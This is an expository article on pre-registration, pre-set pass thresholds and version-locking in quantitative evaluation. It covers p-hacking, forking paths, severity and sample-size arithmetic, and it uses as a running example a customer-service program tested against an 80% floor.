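# Pre-registered thresholds and version-locking in quantitative evaluation

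## What is a pre-registered threshold, and what problem does it address?

Pre-registration is the practice of recording hypotheses, measures, analysis and decision rules in a dated document before anyone has seen the results they govern. A pre-registered threshold is the value of a measured quantity, recorded in such a document, at which a stated conclusion or action follows. Clinical researchers, psychologists, physicists and evaluators of AI systems all use such thresholds. According to *Reducing bias, increasing transparency and calibrating confidence with preregistration*, the practice encourages researchers to make decisions that do not depend on the outcome and lets other people judge how much risk of bias remains.

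Suppose a team builds a program to answer customers' questions and tests it on 500 of them. Before the test, the team writes down that the program must answer at least 80% correctly to go into service. It answers 390 correctly, or 78%, so the team has to say that it failed. If the team had written nothing down, it could have seen the same 78%, announced that 75% is good enough for a program of this sort, and said that the program passed.

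The 78% score is equally informative whether the team sets its threshold before or after seeing it, because the program, questions and answers are the same and readers can apply their own standards. The verdict is less informative if the team sets the threshold afterward. Such a team could have responded to a score of 71% by setting the threshold at 70%, so the program would have passed almost regardless of how it performed. A team that wrote down 80% beforehand ran a real risk of failing. Philosophers of science disagree about whether timing can matter to evidence at all, but the practical case for recording when a threshold was set rests on error rates.

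### Chance, error and the 5% convention

Any score on a finite test is partly luck. To judge whether luck could account for a result, researchers usually start from a null hypothesis, the assumption that there is no real effect, such as that a drug works no better than a placebo or a new program no better than the old one. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as "statistically significant", and the researcher rejects the null hypothesis. *The Statistical Crisis in Science* (Gelman and Loken, 2014) traces p-values to the statistician Ronald Fisher, who studied crop variance in the 1920s and meant them to keep researchers from mistaking patterns in noise for truth.

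A test's false-positive rate is the probability that it gives a positive result when the claim is false. A cutoff of 0.05 holds this rate at 5% if the researcher runs only one test and chose it beforehand. A test's power is the probability that it gives a positive result when an effect of a stated size is real. A test with 80% power misses one in five such effects.

Neither quantity is the probability that a particular success is mistaken. Lakens lists that confusion among the common misconceptions about p-values in *Improving Your Statistical Inferences*. Suppose researchers test 1,000 claims, of which 100 are true, with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate. They will get about 80 correct successes and 45 false ones, so more than a third of their successes are wrong. If the false-positive rate rises to 30%, they will get about 270 false successes, and nearly three quarters of all successes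 will be wrong even if the tests now catch every true claim.

The false-positive rate climbs whenever a researcher has more than one chance to succeed. With one test of a false claim, the probability of avoiding a false positive is 0.95. With 20 independent tests, it falls to 0.95^20, or about 0.36, which leaves a 64% probability of at least one false positive. *The Preregistration Revolution*, by Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues, points out that a published p-value below 0.05 means something very different if it came from one of 20, 200 or 2,000 tests than if it came from the only one. A researcher who knows the number of tests can correct for it, for example by dividing the cutoff by that number. But few researchers know the number, because most of the extra chances do not look like tests.

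### Four ordinary choices

In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) measured how much the false-positive rate rises above 5% when researchers can choose among several analyses. They simulated experiments in which no effect existed. The baseline design had two groups of 20 observations drawn from the same normal distribution. They counted a false positive whenever any of the permitted analyses reached significance. Each figure below is based on 15,000 simulated samples.

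| What the researcher left open | False positives at p < 0.05 | False positives at p < 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| (A) Which of two outcome measures to use, or their average | 9.5% | 2.2% |
| (B) Whether to add 10 observations per group after a failed test | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| (C) Whether to adjust for gender, or for its interaction with the treatment | 11.7% | 2.7% |
| (D) Whether to drop one of three experimental conditions | 12.6% | 2.8% |
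| A and B | 14.4% | 3.3% |
| A, B and C | 30.9% | 8.4% |
| All four | 60.7% | 21.5% |

None of these choices looks alarming on its own. Choosing among outcome measures produces fewer false positives than the roughly 14% expected from three independent tests, because the two simulated measures were correlated and so tended to succeed or fail together. But the effects of the choices compound, and a researcher with all four is more likely than not to find an effect that does not exist. A stricter cutoff is a weak remedy, since at a nominal 1% the actual false-positive rate is still above 21%.

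Choosing when to stop collecting data based on interim results raises the false-positive rate, though many researchers think it harmless. In further simulations, a researcher who started with 10 observations per group, tested again after each additional observation per group, and stopped at the first significant result or at 50 per group got a false positive 22% of the time. Starting with 20 observations per group still gave a rate of 16%. Simmons and colleagues cite a survey in which about 70% of behavioural scientists admitted to basing their stopping decisions on interim results.

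The 61% applies to a researcher who exploits all four freedoms and reports whichever analysis gives a significant result, and a simulation cannot measure how many researchers do that. But real studies offer more than four freedoms. When Simmons and colleagues checked how roughly 30 articles discarded implausible reaction times, they found cutoffs for "too slow" ranging from 1,000 to 5,000 milliseconds, along with several definitions based on percentiles or standard deviations. Any of these rules is defensible, so a researcher can easily choose one because it gives the desired result.

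They also ran an experiment to show the effect these freedoms can have. Twenty students listened to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by The Beatles or an instrumental track, and those who heard The Beatles were, by their dates of birth, nearly a year and a half younger than the others (p = 0.040). The numbers were genuine, but the short report left out that there had been 34 students and a third song, that the students had answered about a dozen questions, and that the researchers had analysed the data after every ten or so participants without deciding in advance when to stop. It also left out that the p-value was 0.33 without an adjustment for the age of each student's father.

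### Searching, rewriting and forking

The Beatles experiment was deliberate p-hacking, which means running many analyses and reporting the one that worked. Most researchers would deny doing this, and many of them would be right. But researchers can also inflate the error rate unintentionally, in two other ways.

One problem is that researchers can write a hypothesis after seeing the results. Kerr (1998) named this HARKing, for "hypothesizing after the results are known", and defined it as presenting a hypothesis based on one's results as though one had held it all along. Kerr's survey data suggested that at least some forms of HARKing were widespread, and that researchers widely regarded them as improper. Nosek and colleagues describe a biomedical scientist who predicts that a treatment will "improve health", measures five health outcomes, sees a benefit on one, and concludes that this was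 the relevant outcome. If the treatment had no effect and the five outcomes were independent, each tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false success would be about 23%. The scientist need not be lying, because hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once it is known, makes it feel as though that outcome was the one they had in mind from the start.

Rubin, in *The Costs of HARKing*, considers some versions of the practice acceptable. Researchers can always retrieve a hypothesis word for word from the published literature after the results are in, in Rubin's view, but can never construct a new one from the results and present it as prior. Rubin accepts suppressing a hypothesis that the researchers did hold only if the study tested it poorly and it has no bearing on the conclusions. This distinction does little to excuse the team with the 75% floor,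 because nobody had published that floor before the test and the team fitted it post hoc to a score already seen.

The remaining route is the hardest to notice, because the researcher runs only one analysis and had the hypothesis from the start. In *The garden of forking paths*, Gelman and Loken (2013) write y for the data and φ for the analytic choices, such as which cases to exclude, which variables to adjust for, and which comparison to make. A pre-registered test is T(y; φ), with φ settled before y exists. Outright fishing is T(y; φ_best(y)), the best result out of many. They think researchers commonly run T(y; φ(y)), a single test whose details depend on the data, so that different data would have led to a different test.

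Their most detailed example is a study by the psychologists Alec Beall and Jessica Tracy, who reported that women at peak fertility were three times more likely to wear red or pink. In reply to criticism, Beall and Tracy said they had set out to test that one hypothesis, and Gelman and Loken accept this. But the hypothesis didn't settle how to group the colours or which days to compare. A pattern only for pink, or only for red, would have fitted the theory just as well. Beall and Tracy counted days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle as fertile and compared them with all other days. A similar study in the same journal in the same year compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and dropped the rest. Either rule would have seemed natural to a researcher if the data happened to favour it.

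Gelman and Loken acknowledge that it is awkward to fault researchers for what they would have done with data they never saw. They answer that a p-value already depends on data nobody saw, so anyone who relies on one has to consider what the researchers would have done with other data. The American Statistical Association had stated that valid conclusions require knowing how many analyses the researchers conducted. Gelman (2016), in *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values*, objected that one also has to know which analyses they would have conducted had the data been different. A researcher can insist that nothing would have changed, but an outsider can't check this without a dated plan. The finding about clothing may still be true, but its p-value is weaker evidence than it looks.

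The psychologists Brian Nosek, Jeffrey Spies and Matt Motyl found a large, statistically significant relationship between political extremism and a tendency to see shades of grey as closer to black or white. Before publishing, they repeated the study on a large new sample, with the protocol and analysis fixed in advance. Gelman and Loken report that the replication had a 99% chance of reaching significance if the original estimate of the effect was correct. The result was p = 0.59. This is only one case, and the original estimate was presumably much too large, which would make the real chance lower than 99%. But inflated estimates are to be expected when researchers can choose their analysis after seeing the data.

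### What each commitment takes away

Announcing a floor afterwards is therefore one of many free choices, and a commitment that removes one may leave the others open.

A pre-registered threshold prevents a team from choosing, after seeing the result, where one conclusion ends and another begins. A floor is a threshold that a result must reach or exceed to count as a success, so it also settles which direction counts as success and how to treat a borderline result. If the floor is 400 correct answers, 400 passes and 399 fails. Floors are usually paired with one-sided tests, which count only deviations in one pre-stated direction as evidence. A margin is the largest difference that the team declares in advance it will treat as unimportant. It matters when the claim is that two things are about equally good. If a cheaper version of the program scores 75% and the original scores 78%, a team without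 a margin can call the three-point difference trivial when it wants to save money and serious when it does not.

Numerical thresholds alone don't determine what happens when a program misses them. Our team might concede that 78% falls short of 80% and still deploy the program with a warning label. A threshold document is a dated, versioned text that states the thresholds and what follows from crossing them. It prevents the team from making such an exception, or at least makes the exception visible.

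A team can also change what the number describes. Suppose it keeps its 80% floor but later decides that 15 of the questions the program got wrong were ambiguous, and drops them. The score is now 390 out of 485, or 80.4%, so the program passes. Version-locking prevents this by fixing and identifying the exact data, code, prompts, scorer and system version that the evaluation uses.

A test is confirmatory if researchers settled its hypothesis, analysis and decision rule without knowing the results. An analysis that they chose or changed after seeing results is exploratory, and should be used to suggest hypotheses for the next test. Pre-registration allows exploration. The team may well be right about the 15 questions, and can say so, as long as it reports the 80.4% as a figure it arrived at after seeing the results.

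### From de Groot to AI evaluation

The idea is older than the worry about p-hacking. In a 1956 article, translated in 2014 as *The meaning of "significance" for different types of research*, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot argued that statistical inference makes sense only for research that tests hypotheses. He accepted tests on exploratory material "just as long as one realizes that they do not have evidential impact". Zwaan (2014), in *Back to the Future*, quotes the article's requirement that the details of the testing procedure be "registered in advance", and adds that only two other works had cited the article in nearly sixty years.

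Medicine was the first field to put registration into practice, partly for reasons other than preventing bias. *Practical routes to preregistration* (Binney, Smith and colleagues, 2025) reports that trial registries were originally meant to help clinicians and prospective participants find ongoing trials, and that their value against biased reporting became apparent later. Registration remained largely voluntary until the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (2004) announced that its 11 member journals would make it a condition of publication. Any trial that began enrolling patients after July 1, 2005 had to be in a public registry by the time enrolment started, and trials already under way had until September 13 of that year. The rule had force because researchers wanted to publish in those journals. It guaranteed a public record that the trial existed, but not a full analysis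 plan.

Psychologists put more weight on pre-registration after 2011. That year, Simmons and colleagues mainly proposed disclosure: researchers should list every measure and condition, and report results with and without exclusions and adjustments. Only the rule for ending data collection had to be set beforehand. In *False-Positive Citations*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) wrote that the integrity of experimental psychology depends on disclosure, on shared materials and data, and especially on pre-registering analyses. By then social scientists could deposit time-stamped plans in their own public registries, such as AsPredicted and the Open Science Framework (OSF). Bakker, in *Improving the Quality and Specificity of Preregistration*, reports that the number of pre-registrations on OSF rose from 38 in 2012 to 36,675 by the end of 2019.

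Binney and colleagues call storing a plan in a registry of this kind the weakest route for controlling bias, because nobody reviews the substance of the plan and few journals ask their reviewers to compare it with the finished article. They consider the strongest route to be the Registered Report, which the journal *Cortex* introduced. Reviewers assess the introduction and methods before the study begins, and the journal commits in principle to publishing the outcome whatever it is. This removes authors' and editors' freedom to leave a disappointing result unpublished, which no threshold can do.

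By 2026 the practice had spread to AI evaluation in two different forms. Leading developers publish threshold documents that state which safeguards they promise to have in place at given levels of dangerous capability. Some researchers also register their experiments on AI models in advance, as psychologists do, although they can privately retest a model far more easily than human participants.

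## Why should the date of a threshold change what a result shows?

Suppose two programs each score 82% on the same test, and each team reports a pass with a threshold of 80%. One team recorded its threshold a month before the test, and the other chose it an hour afterward. Both scores clear the threshold, so it is not obvious why one pass should be more convincing than the other.

Philosophers of science have argued about cases like this since the nineteenth century, using the terms prediction and accommodation. A theory accommodates data that its author used to build it and predicts data that its author did not use. Predictivism is the view that data support a theory more strongly when the theory predicted them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the dispute to William Whewell, who held that a theory can't predict a surprising result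 correctly by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes "impress the ignorant vulgar", and John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". Keynes thought that people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason to believe it, and that this reason accounts for the extra support.

The sceptics are right that the order of events doesn't matter by itself. Astronomers knew about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein proposed general relativity, but physicists still counted it as strong evidence for the theory because Einstein had not built the theory to fit it. Choi's *Preregistration and Predictivism* uses this case to explain why philosophers mostly ask whether the theorist used the data, not whether the theory or the data came first. Awkwardly, that test can also make support for a theory seem to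 depend on who proposes it. Suppose one scientist builds a theory from two sets of data, and another arrives at the same theory from only one of them. The remaining set then seems to support the theory when the second scientist proposes it but not when the first does.

Still, prediction seems to matter. If it made no difference, a scientist who falsely claimed to have predicted her data would be telling a harmless lie. *State of the field* discusses such a scientist and cites the view that her lie resembles fabricating results.

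### Prediction as a symptom

One answer, which philosophers call weak predictivism, is that a successful prediction is a sign of something else that matters, not better evidence in itself. This view is much less contentious than the strong version, which Choi says philosophers have long considered untenable.

Patrick Maher's coin-tossing example suggests why the date might matter. One person watches 99 tosses of a coin, recites the results, and adds that the 100th toss will be heads. Another person writes down the same 100 results before anyone tosses the coin, and gets the first 99 right. The observer's guess about the last toss has no better than an even chance of being right, but few people would bet against the predictor. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is (1/2)^99, so the predictor almost certainly has a reliable method, even if nobody can imagine what it is.

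The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a variation by Marc Lange in which the 99 results strictly alternate between heads and tails. In that case, the observer's forecast is about as credible as the predictor's, because anyone can see the pattern and it hardly matters who saw the tosses first.

Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, argue that accommodation is defective only when the methods behind it fail to guard against overfitting. Overfitting means adjusting a theory so closely to the data that it captures accidents of the sample as well as the underlying pattern. Measurements contain errors, so a curve that passes through every point will usually predict new points worse than a smoother curve that misses a few. Statisticians can correct for this with the Akaike criterion, which estimates a model's predictive accuracy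 by taking the log of the probability that its best-fitting version assigns to the data and subtracting the number of adjustable parameters. A straight line with 2 parameters and a log probability of −40 scores −42. A wavier curve with 8 parameters might fit better, at −37, but it scores −45.

Hitchcock and Sober imagine two scientists with the same data. Annie Accommodator fits her theory to all of it, while Penny Predictor fits hers to part of it and correctly predicts the rest. If we can see both theories and calculate both scores, it doesn't matter who saw which data or when. If we can't, Penny's success is evidence that she did not overfit, and we have no such evidence about Annie.

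A floor is an adjustable parameter too. Suppose a team sets its floor at 78% because its program has just scored 78%. On a new set of 500 questions, chance would typically move the score by about two points in either direction, so the same program would miss the floor about half the time.

### Severity

Overfitting can make a fitted floor fail on new data. A fitted pass is also poor evidence about the data in hand, as the philosopher Deborah Mayo's notion of severity explains. A claim passes a severe test if it would probably have failed, or done less well, had it been false. In the simplest case, severity is 1 minus the p-value (Mayo, 2026, *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale*). One planned test that succeeds at the 5% level therefore has a severity of at least 0.95. If the researcher ran 20 independent tests and reported whichever one succeeded, that minimum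 drops to 0.36.

Lakens (2019) argues in *The Value of Preregistration for Psychological Science* that the reason to pre-register a plan is to let other people judge how severe the test was. Researchers who only wanted to avoid bias could make a mental note of their plan and stick to it. Lakens compares HARKing (hypothesizing after the results are known) to a Texas sharpshooter firing at a barn and then drawing the bullseye around the holes.

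Setting a threshold in advance does not make a test severe, though. Lakens points out that a dart player who calls the bullseye and hits it impresses us more than one who calls the board and hits it. A team that registers a floor of 30% for a program whose previous version scored 75% is like the second player. Registration only makes it easier for readers to see that such a study was uninformative. Lakens therefore wants researchers to register which results would count against their prediction, as well as which analysis they will run.

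A test can be severe even if the hypothesis wasn't fixed in advance. Mayo gives the example of police who search a whole database for a match to a criminal's DNA. The hypothesis that a particular person left the sample comes from the data, but the search tests it severely because false matches are rare. If the database holds a million profiles and the false-match rate is one in a billion, the chance of any false match is about 0.1%. In another of Mayo's examples, she worked out what sort of car had dented her Camaro by looking for a tail fin that matched the dent.

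These cases counter Ronald Giere's argument that facts used to build a hypothesis can't support it because they could not have refuted it. Mayo replies that Giere conflated two claims. A hypothesis built from the data will fit them whatever they are, but it doesn't follow that it will fit them even if it is false. If a teacher averages a class's test scores and reports the result as the class average, the claim comes entirely from the data and could hardly be false.

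The same distinction determines what a team can claim after seeing its score. From 390 correct answers out of 500, it can estimate that its program's true accuracy is between roughly 74% and 82%. That estimate is well supported even though nobody predicted it, because the method used to calculate it seldom gives a range that misses the true value. But if the team chooses a floor of 75% after seeing the score and announces that the program "passed", the announcement doesn't have that kind of support.

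### What suspicion costs

Readers usually can't tell whether a team chose its minimum passing score to fit the score it got, but they can work out how much this uncertainty should lower their confidence in the team's result.

The strength of evidence for a claim depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. With 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, a pass has a probability of 0.80 if the claim is true and 0.05 if it is false, so the ratio is 16 to 1. If the team always sets its threshold just below the score after seeing it, a pass is certain whether or not the claim is true, so the ratio is 1 to 1 and the reader learns nothing about the claim from the pass.

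Now suppose the reader thinks there is a 20% chance that the team fitted the floor. If the claim is true, the probability of a pass is 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.84. If it is false, the probability is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.24. The ratio is 3.5 to 1. The table gives the figures for other levels of suspicion, and the last column shows the probability that the claim is true after a pass, for a reader who initially gave it a 10% chance.

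| Chance that the team fitted the floor | Pass if claim is true | Pass if claim is false | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the claim is true, given a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.05 | 16 | 64% |
| 5% | 0.81 | 0.10 | 8.3 | 48% |
| 20% | 0.84 | 0.24 | 3.5 | 28% |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.53 | 1.7 | 16% |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 | 10% |

Even a 5% chance that the threshold was fitted to the result cuts the likelihood ratio roughly in half, because a false claim always passes a fitted threshold but rarely passes one set in advance.

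A larger or more accurate test can't compensate for the chance that the team chose its threshold to fit the result. A false claim passes whenever the team does this, so the likelihood ratio from a pass can't exceed 1 divided by the probability that the team did it. If a reader puts that probability at 20%, the ratio is at most 5 to 1, even if the test never makes a mistake.

A reported failure is just as informative when the floor is undated as when it is dated. A team that fits its floor to the result never fails, so any failure must come from a team that did not. The failure is therefore 0.95/0.20, or 4.75, times as probable if the claim is false as if it is true, however strongly the reader suspects that the floor was fitted.

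Peikert, Ernst and Brandmaier (2023), in *Why does preregistration increase the persuasiveness of evidence?*, make a related calculation for a reader who does not know the real false-positive rate. They also assume 80% power and a 10% initial chance that the hypothesis is true. If the false-positive rate is known to be 1%, a favourable result raises that chance to 90%. If the rate could be anything from 1% to 100%, with every value equally likely, the result raises it to only 22%. A favourable result from an exploratory study with a known rate of 20% raises it to 31%. On these assumptions, an openly exploratory study with a registered procedure is therefore more persuasive than an unregistered study whose false-positive rate appears to be 1%.

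Peikert and colleagues conclude that the purpose of registration is to reduce uncertainty about the procedure. I think that is nearly right, but the uncertainty itself isn't the problem.

 

A reader who thinks the rate could be anywhere from 1% to 100% is assuming an average of about 50%. A reader who knew the rate was 50% would end up even lower, at 15%. Registration helps a careful team by ruling out bad rates. If the registered plan reveals a bad rate, readers should trust the result less than before.

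Some statisticians would object to considering the procedure at all. According to the likelihood principle, the evidence in a set of data depends only on how probable each hypothesis makes the observed data, so the researcher's plans are irrelevant. Mayo quotes Richard Royall, a defender of the principle, who accepted that the probability of misleading evidence matters when planning a study but not when interpreting its results. She sees a tension between this position and the popular enthusiasm for pre-registration. Schubert, Steinhilber and colleagues (2025), in *Improving statistical reporting in psychology*, note that Bayesians generally worry less about optional stopping, but that not everyone agrees with them.

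The calculation with the 20% suspicion doesn't violate the principle, however. The reader has observed only an announcement that the program passed, and a team that fits its floors is more likely to make that announcement whether or not the claim is true. A reader who had every answer, marking decision and discarded analysis could work from the score directly and ignore the date.

### Weak theories

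Some critics think pre-registration addresses the wrong problem. Choi lists Szollosi and colleagues (2020) among those who argue that it distracts from the underdeveloped theories behind much research, and Peikert and colleagues cite the same paper for the criticism that registration is neither necessary nor sufficient for good science. If a theory is so vague that almost any outcome would fit it, a prediction from it is still only a guess, even when it is dated. Rubin (2025), in *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper’s philosophy*, adds that a lucky guess may even get undeserved credit because it was registered.

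The Psychonomic Society's *Preregistration of a forking path* makes a similar point about analyses. If several equally defensible analyses of the same data give different answers, it is sensible to conclude that the data can't settle the question. A researcher who arbitrarily registers one of those analyses will never find this out, and will probably become more confident instead.

Defenders of registration concede much of this. Peikert and colleagues accept that some theories make no risky predictions and that registration will not change that. They imagine a psychologist who wants to show that people need insight to make the number eight out of five matches. If the psychologist first shows participants the answer, VIII, and they all copy it, their success is not evidence of insight, even if the plan was registered. When several analyses are equally good, researchers can register a plan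 to run them all and report the spread of results. *Don’t Interfere with my Art* agrees that registration may be less useful while scientists are still guessing at hypotheses, but warns that people will mistake the results of this early work for compelling evidence.

The objection holds against anyone who claims that registration fixes bad theories or bad measures. If the 500 test questions are nothing like the ones customers ask, passing a pre-registered threshold shows only that the program can answer questions like those 500. But the objection is no reason to put equal trust in a pass on the same questions when the threshold has no recorded date.

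### Confirmatory and exploratory

Another complaint is that the distinction between confirmatory and exploratory research has no agreed basis in statistics or philosophy. Rubin cites Devezer and colleagues (2021) among the critics who argue this. These critics also question the rule against using the same data twice. Researchers routinely check whether their data satisfy a test's assumptions and then run the test on those data. Mayo defends this practice by arguing that researchers use the check and the test to answer different questions, and Rubin agrees that it involves no circular reasoning.

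A working definition based on what the researchers knew beforehand is good enough for practical purposes, but the critics are right that the label doesn't determine how much a result is worth. In an example from Lakens, researchers register a test for a straight-line relationship, find none, and then notice a curve. They consider the curve a weak exploratory finding. A reviewer who has seen the same curve in several unpublished studies, and would never have predicted a straight line, considers it well tested. The reviewer then finds in the raw data that the researchers stopped collecting data early, and that they could have calculated the outcome in eight ways, only one of which gives a significant curve. The reviewer now thinks the finding is probably a product of selective reporting. Lakens regards both of the reviewer's judgments as reasonable, although the analysis was exploratory the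 whole time.

Peikert and colleagues would replace the two labels with a scale, the probability that the study would have failed to produce favourable evidence if the hypothesis were false. On this view, exploration also benefits from a plan. A researcher who registers a search through 30 correlations tells readers how many tests to correct for. The likelihood calculation doesn't use the labels either, only the probabilities of a pass.

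### Popper's severity

Rubin's 2025 article is the most searching critique, because it grants that severity matters and asks whose severity is at stake. Advocates of registration often invoke Karl Popper, who held that scientists should try to refute their theories. But Popper measured the severity of a test differently from Mayo. Write h for the hypothesis, b for background knowledge and e for the evidence. Popper's measure is

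p(e | h, b) / p(e | b),

or how much more probable the hypothesis makes the evidence than background knowledge does alone. If those probabilities are 80% and 5%, the severity is 16. It is still 16 if the researcher ran dozens of analyses to find e and invented h the same evening, because nothing in the formula refers to how anyone chose them.

Popper also required tests to be "sincere", meaning that the evidence had to be improbable given background knowledge and that an accepted rival theory had to predict something else. This did not depend on the researcher's motives, and other scientists could judge both conditions from the published work. Popper trusted their criticism to correct for individual bias, so on Rubin's reading a registered plan adds nothing that the critics need.

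Rubin applies the same reasoning to error rates. Suppose a researcher registers three tests at the 5% level and reports only the one that succeeds. Mayo would say that the real false-positive rate is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. Rubin replies that a claim about one hypothesis rests only on the test of that hypothesis, so its error rate is still 5%.

Rubin seems to be right about Popper, and Mayo has said that her approach doesn't belong in a Popperian framework. But this is mainly a reason for advocates to stop citing Popper. The 5% figure correctly describes how often the first test would succeed by luck, but a reader of published successes needs to know how often a researcher who reports the best of three tests would have a success to report by luck. Mayo objects that Popper's approach leaves readers to detect cherry-picking by intuition, when it should show up in the statistics.

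Popper's approach also fits thresholds badly. A floor of 80% for a customer-service program comes from a decision about what service is acceptable, and usually no rival theory predicts a different score. Rubin accepts that registration can be useful in industrial quality control, where testers know which features of the test matter, how small a difference they care about, and what each kind of error costs. Deciding whether a program is good enough to release is much closer to quality control than to testing a theory of physics.

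### Plans that bend

Rubin's other argument applies even if we accept Mayo's account. Suppose a researcher registers a standard t-test, but would switch to a variant called Welch's t-test if the two groups turned out to have unequal variances. Across many repetitions of the study, the researcher would use both tests, and unexpected features of other samples would lead to other changes. Nobody can list these changes in advance, so the number of possible tests, k, is unknown. The false-positive rate is 1 − (1 − α)^k, where α is the rate for a single test, so it is unknown too. This holds even for a study that followed its plan exactly, if the researcher would have departed from the plan given different data. Rubin concludes that a flexible plan is no more transparent than no plan.

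This goes too far, because the formula describes a researcher who runs k independent tests and claims success if any of them succeeds. Someone who switches to Welch's test because the variances differ runs only one test on each sample. If the reason for switching is unrelated to whether the result is favourable, the false-positive rate may barely change. Mayo and the statistician David Cox make the same allowance for an analyst who takes logarithms of the data to make the relationship look straighter. Rubin answers that the better-fitting analysis will sometimes also be the more significant one, and that readers would then have to know why the analyst chose it.

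That is a real difficulty, but a dated plan reduces it because readers can see that the researcher switched tests, run the registered test themselves, and compare the results. Even if the researcher picked the more favourable of the two, two tests at the 5% level give a false positive at most 10% of the time, so a likelihood ratio of 16 would fall to 8 at worst. Without a plan, readers don't know how many tests to allow for.

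Refusing to deviate also has drawbacks. Peikert and colleagues consider a plan that omits how to handle missing values. If the researchers can't analyse the data without deciding this, following the plan to the letter leaves them with no result. They should make the decision and report it, and accept that readers will be somewhat less persuaded than if they had planned for it.

### What the date is evidence of

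A date is evidence about the procedure that produced a result. These arguments support that claim, but not the stronger claim that a prediction supports a theory just because it came first. A date can't make a hypothesis true or a program accurate, and it adds little for readers who can already see how the researchers made their choices, as in Lakens's example of studies where the theory or the data allow only one possible analysis. It is most useful when there were many possible choices and the only people who know how they were made wanted the result to pass.

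Committing to a floor can also tempt a team to adjust its data. Dellsén (2021) argues in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction* that accommodated data are less likely to have been manipulated or fabricated, because someone who can adjust the hypothesis has no need to adjust the data. A team that has publicly committed to 400 correct answers and gets 396 can no longer move the floor, but it may still be able to mark four doubtful answers more generously.

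## How is a floor set and tested?

A team that registers a floor of 80% still has to decide whether the score itself must reach 80%, or whether the lowest true accuracy reasonably compatible with the score must. The same result often passes the first rule and fails the second, so a team that registers only the number can later pick whichever rule suits it.

### The score or its lower bound

Suppose the team improves its customer-service program and tests it on 400 new questions. Under the simpler rule, the program passes if it answers at least 320 correctly. Its true accuracy is the share it would get right given an endless supply of similar questions. If its true accuracy is exactly 80%, the program passes about half the time. At 78%, it still passes nearly one time in five.

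Under the stricter rule, the team calculates a lower confidence bound from the score, using a method that puts the bound above the true accuracy in only 5% of tests. The program passes if this bound is above 80%. At a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error of a score on 400 questions, meaning its typical variation by chance, is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 400) = 0.02, or two percentage points. A score lands more than 1.645 standard errors above the true accuracy only 5% of the time, so the program needs more than 0.80 + 1.645 × 0.02, or about 83.3%, which takes at least 334 correct answers.

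| True accuracy | Chance of 320 or more correct | Chance of 334 or more correct |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1% | under 0.1% |
| 78% | 18% | 0.4% |
| 80% | 53% | 4% |
| 82% | 86% | 24% |
| 85% | over 99% | 82% |
| 88% | over 99% | over 99% |

The stricter rule keeps the false-positive rate below 5%. A program with a true accuracy of 85% passes about 82% of the time (83% without the rounding to whole answers), but one with a true accuracy of 82%, which is also above the floor, fails three times out of four.

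The right rule depends on what happens when the program gives a wrong answer. If a customer has to make one extra phone call, the team may be happy to treat 79% and 81% accuracy as nearly the same, and the simpler rule is enough. If someone could be hurt, the team should have to show that the program is good enough, which the stricter rule requires. Because the stricter rule uses the lower bound, it in effect requires a score of 83.5% on this test, so a team that uses it should set the floor at the worst accuracy it would tolerate rather than the accuracy it hopes for.

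The number of questions matters as much as the floor. Write p₀ for the floor, p₁ for the accuracy the team expects, and z for the number of standard errors that corresponds to each error rate. The test then needs about

n = [ (z_α √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀) ]²

questions. With a 5% false-positive rate (z_α = 1.645) and 80% power (z_β = 0.84), a program whose true accuracy is 85% needs about 370 questions to clear a floor of 80%. A program at 82% needs about 2,400. The distance to the floor is squared, so a team that expects to be only slightly above its floor needs a far larger test or must accept that it will probably fail.

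### One direction or two

The lower-bound rule is a one-sided test, because only a score above the floor counts as success. A two-sided test splits its 5% significance level between the two directions, so a result has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from the null value. The one-sided test needs about 21% fewer questions to reach 80% power.

That saving is legitimate if the team chose the direction before seeing any results, and if a result in the opposite direction would lead to the same decision as no difference. A floor usually meets both conditions. A program that scores 60% stays out of service, and so does one that scores 79%. A comparison between two sets of instructions for the program often fails the second condition, because the team would want to report it if the new instructions were clearly worse.

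Choosing the direction of a one-sided test after seeing the results doubles the false-positive rate. If the two sets of instructions are equally good, the new set will look better by at least 1.645 standard errors 5% of the time, and worse by at least that much another 5% of the time. A team that tests in whichever direction the results point will therefore find a "significant" difference 10% of the time, and readers can't tell from the published p-value whether the team chose the direction in advance.

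Clinical trials usually remove the temptation by holding one-sided tests to a 2.5% significance level. A result must then be at least 1.96 standard errors above the null value, whether the researchers call their test one-sided or two-sided. For the program with 400 questions, this raises the requirement from 334 correct answers to 336 and lowers the power at a true accuracy of 85% from 82% to 74%.

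Software can enforce part of this discipline. *TACET* (Abuah, 2026) describes a language, embedded in Python, for writing statistical analyses of AI systems and other software. Every comparison in Tacet is two-sided unless the program recorded a direction before it read the data. Tacet also tracks which observations an analysis examined to select its sample. An analyst can select questions by topic and still use a one-sided test, but selecting the questions that a particular system got wrong uses the outcomes and permanently rules out a one-sided test, whatever the motive. These checks only cover data that the analyst reads through the program, so someone who has already studied a public leaderboard can still record a direction that looks like a prediction.

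Such checks would be useful partly because many researchers don't test their comparisons. Abuah cites a survey of 180 experimental papers on language processing in which only 63 checked statistical significance and only 36 used a correct test.

### Showing that a difference is small

Floors are for claims that something is good enough. Teams also claim that one thing is as good as another, for example that a compressed AI model performs as well as the original. A common mistake is to test for a difference, fail to find one, and announce that the two are equal.

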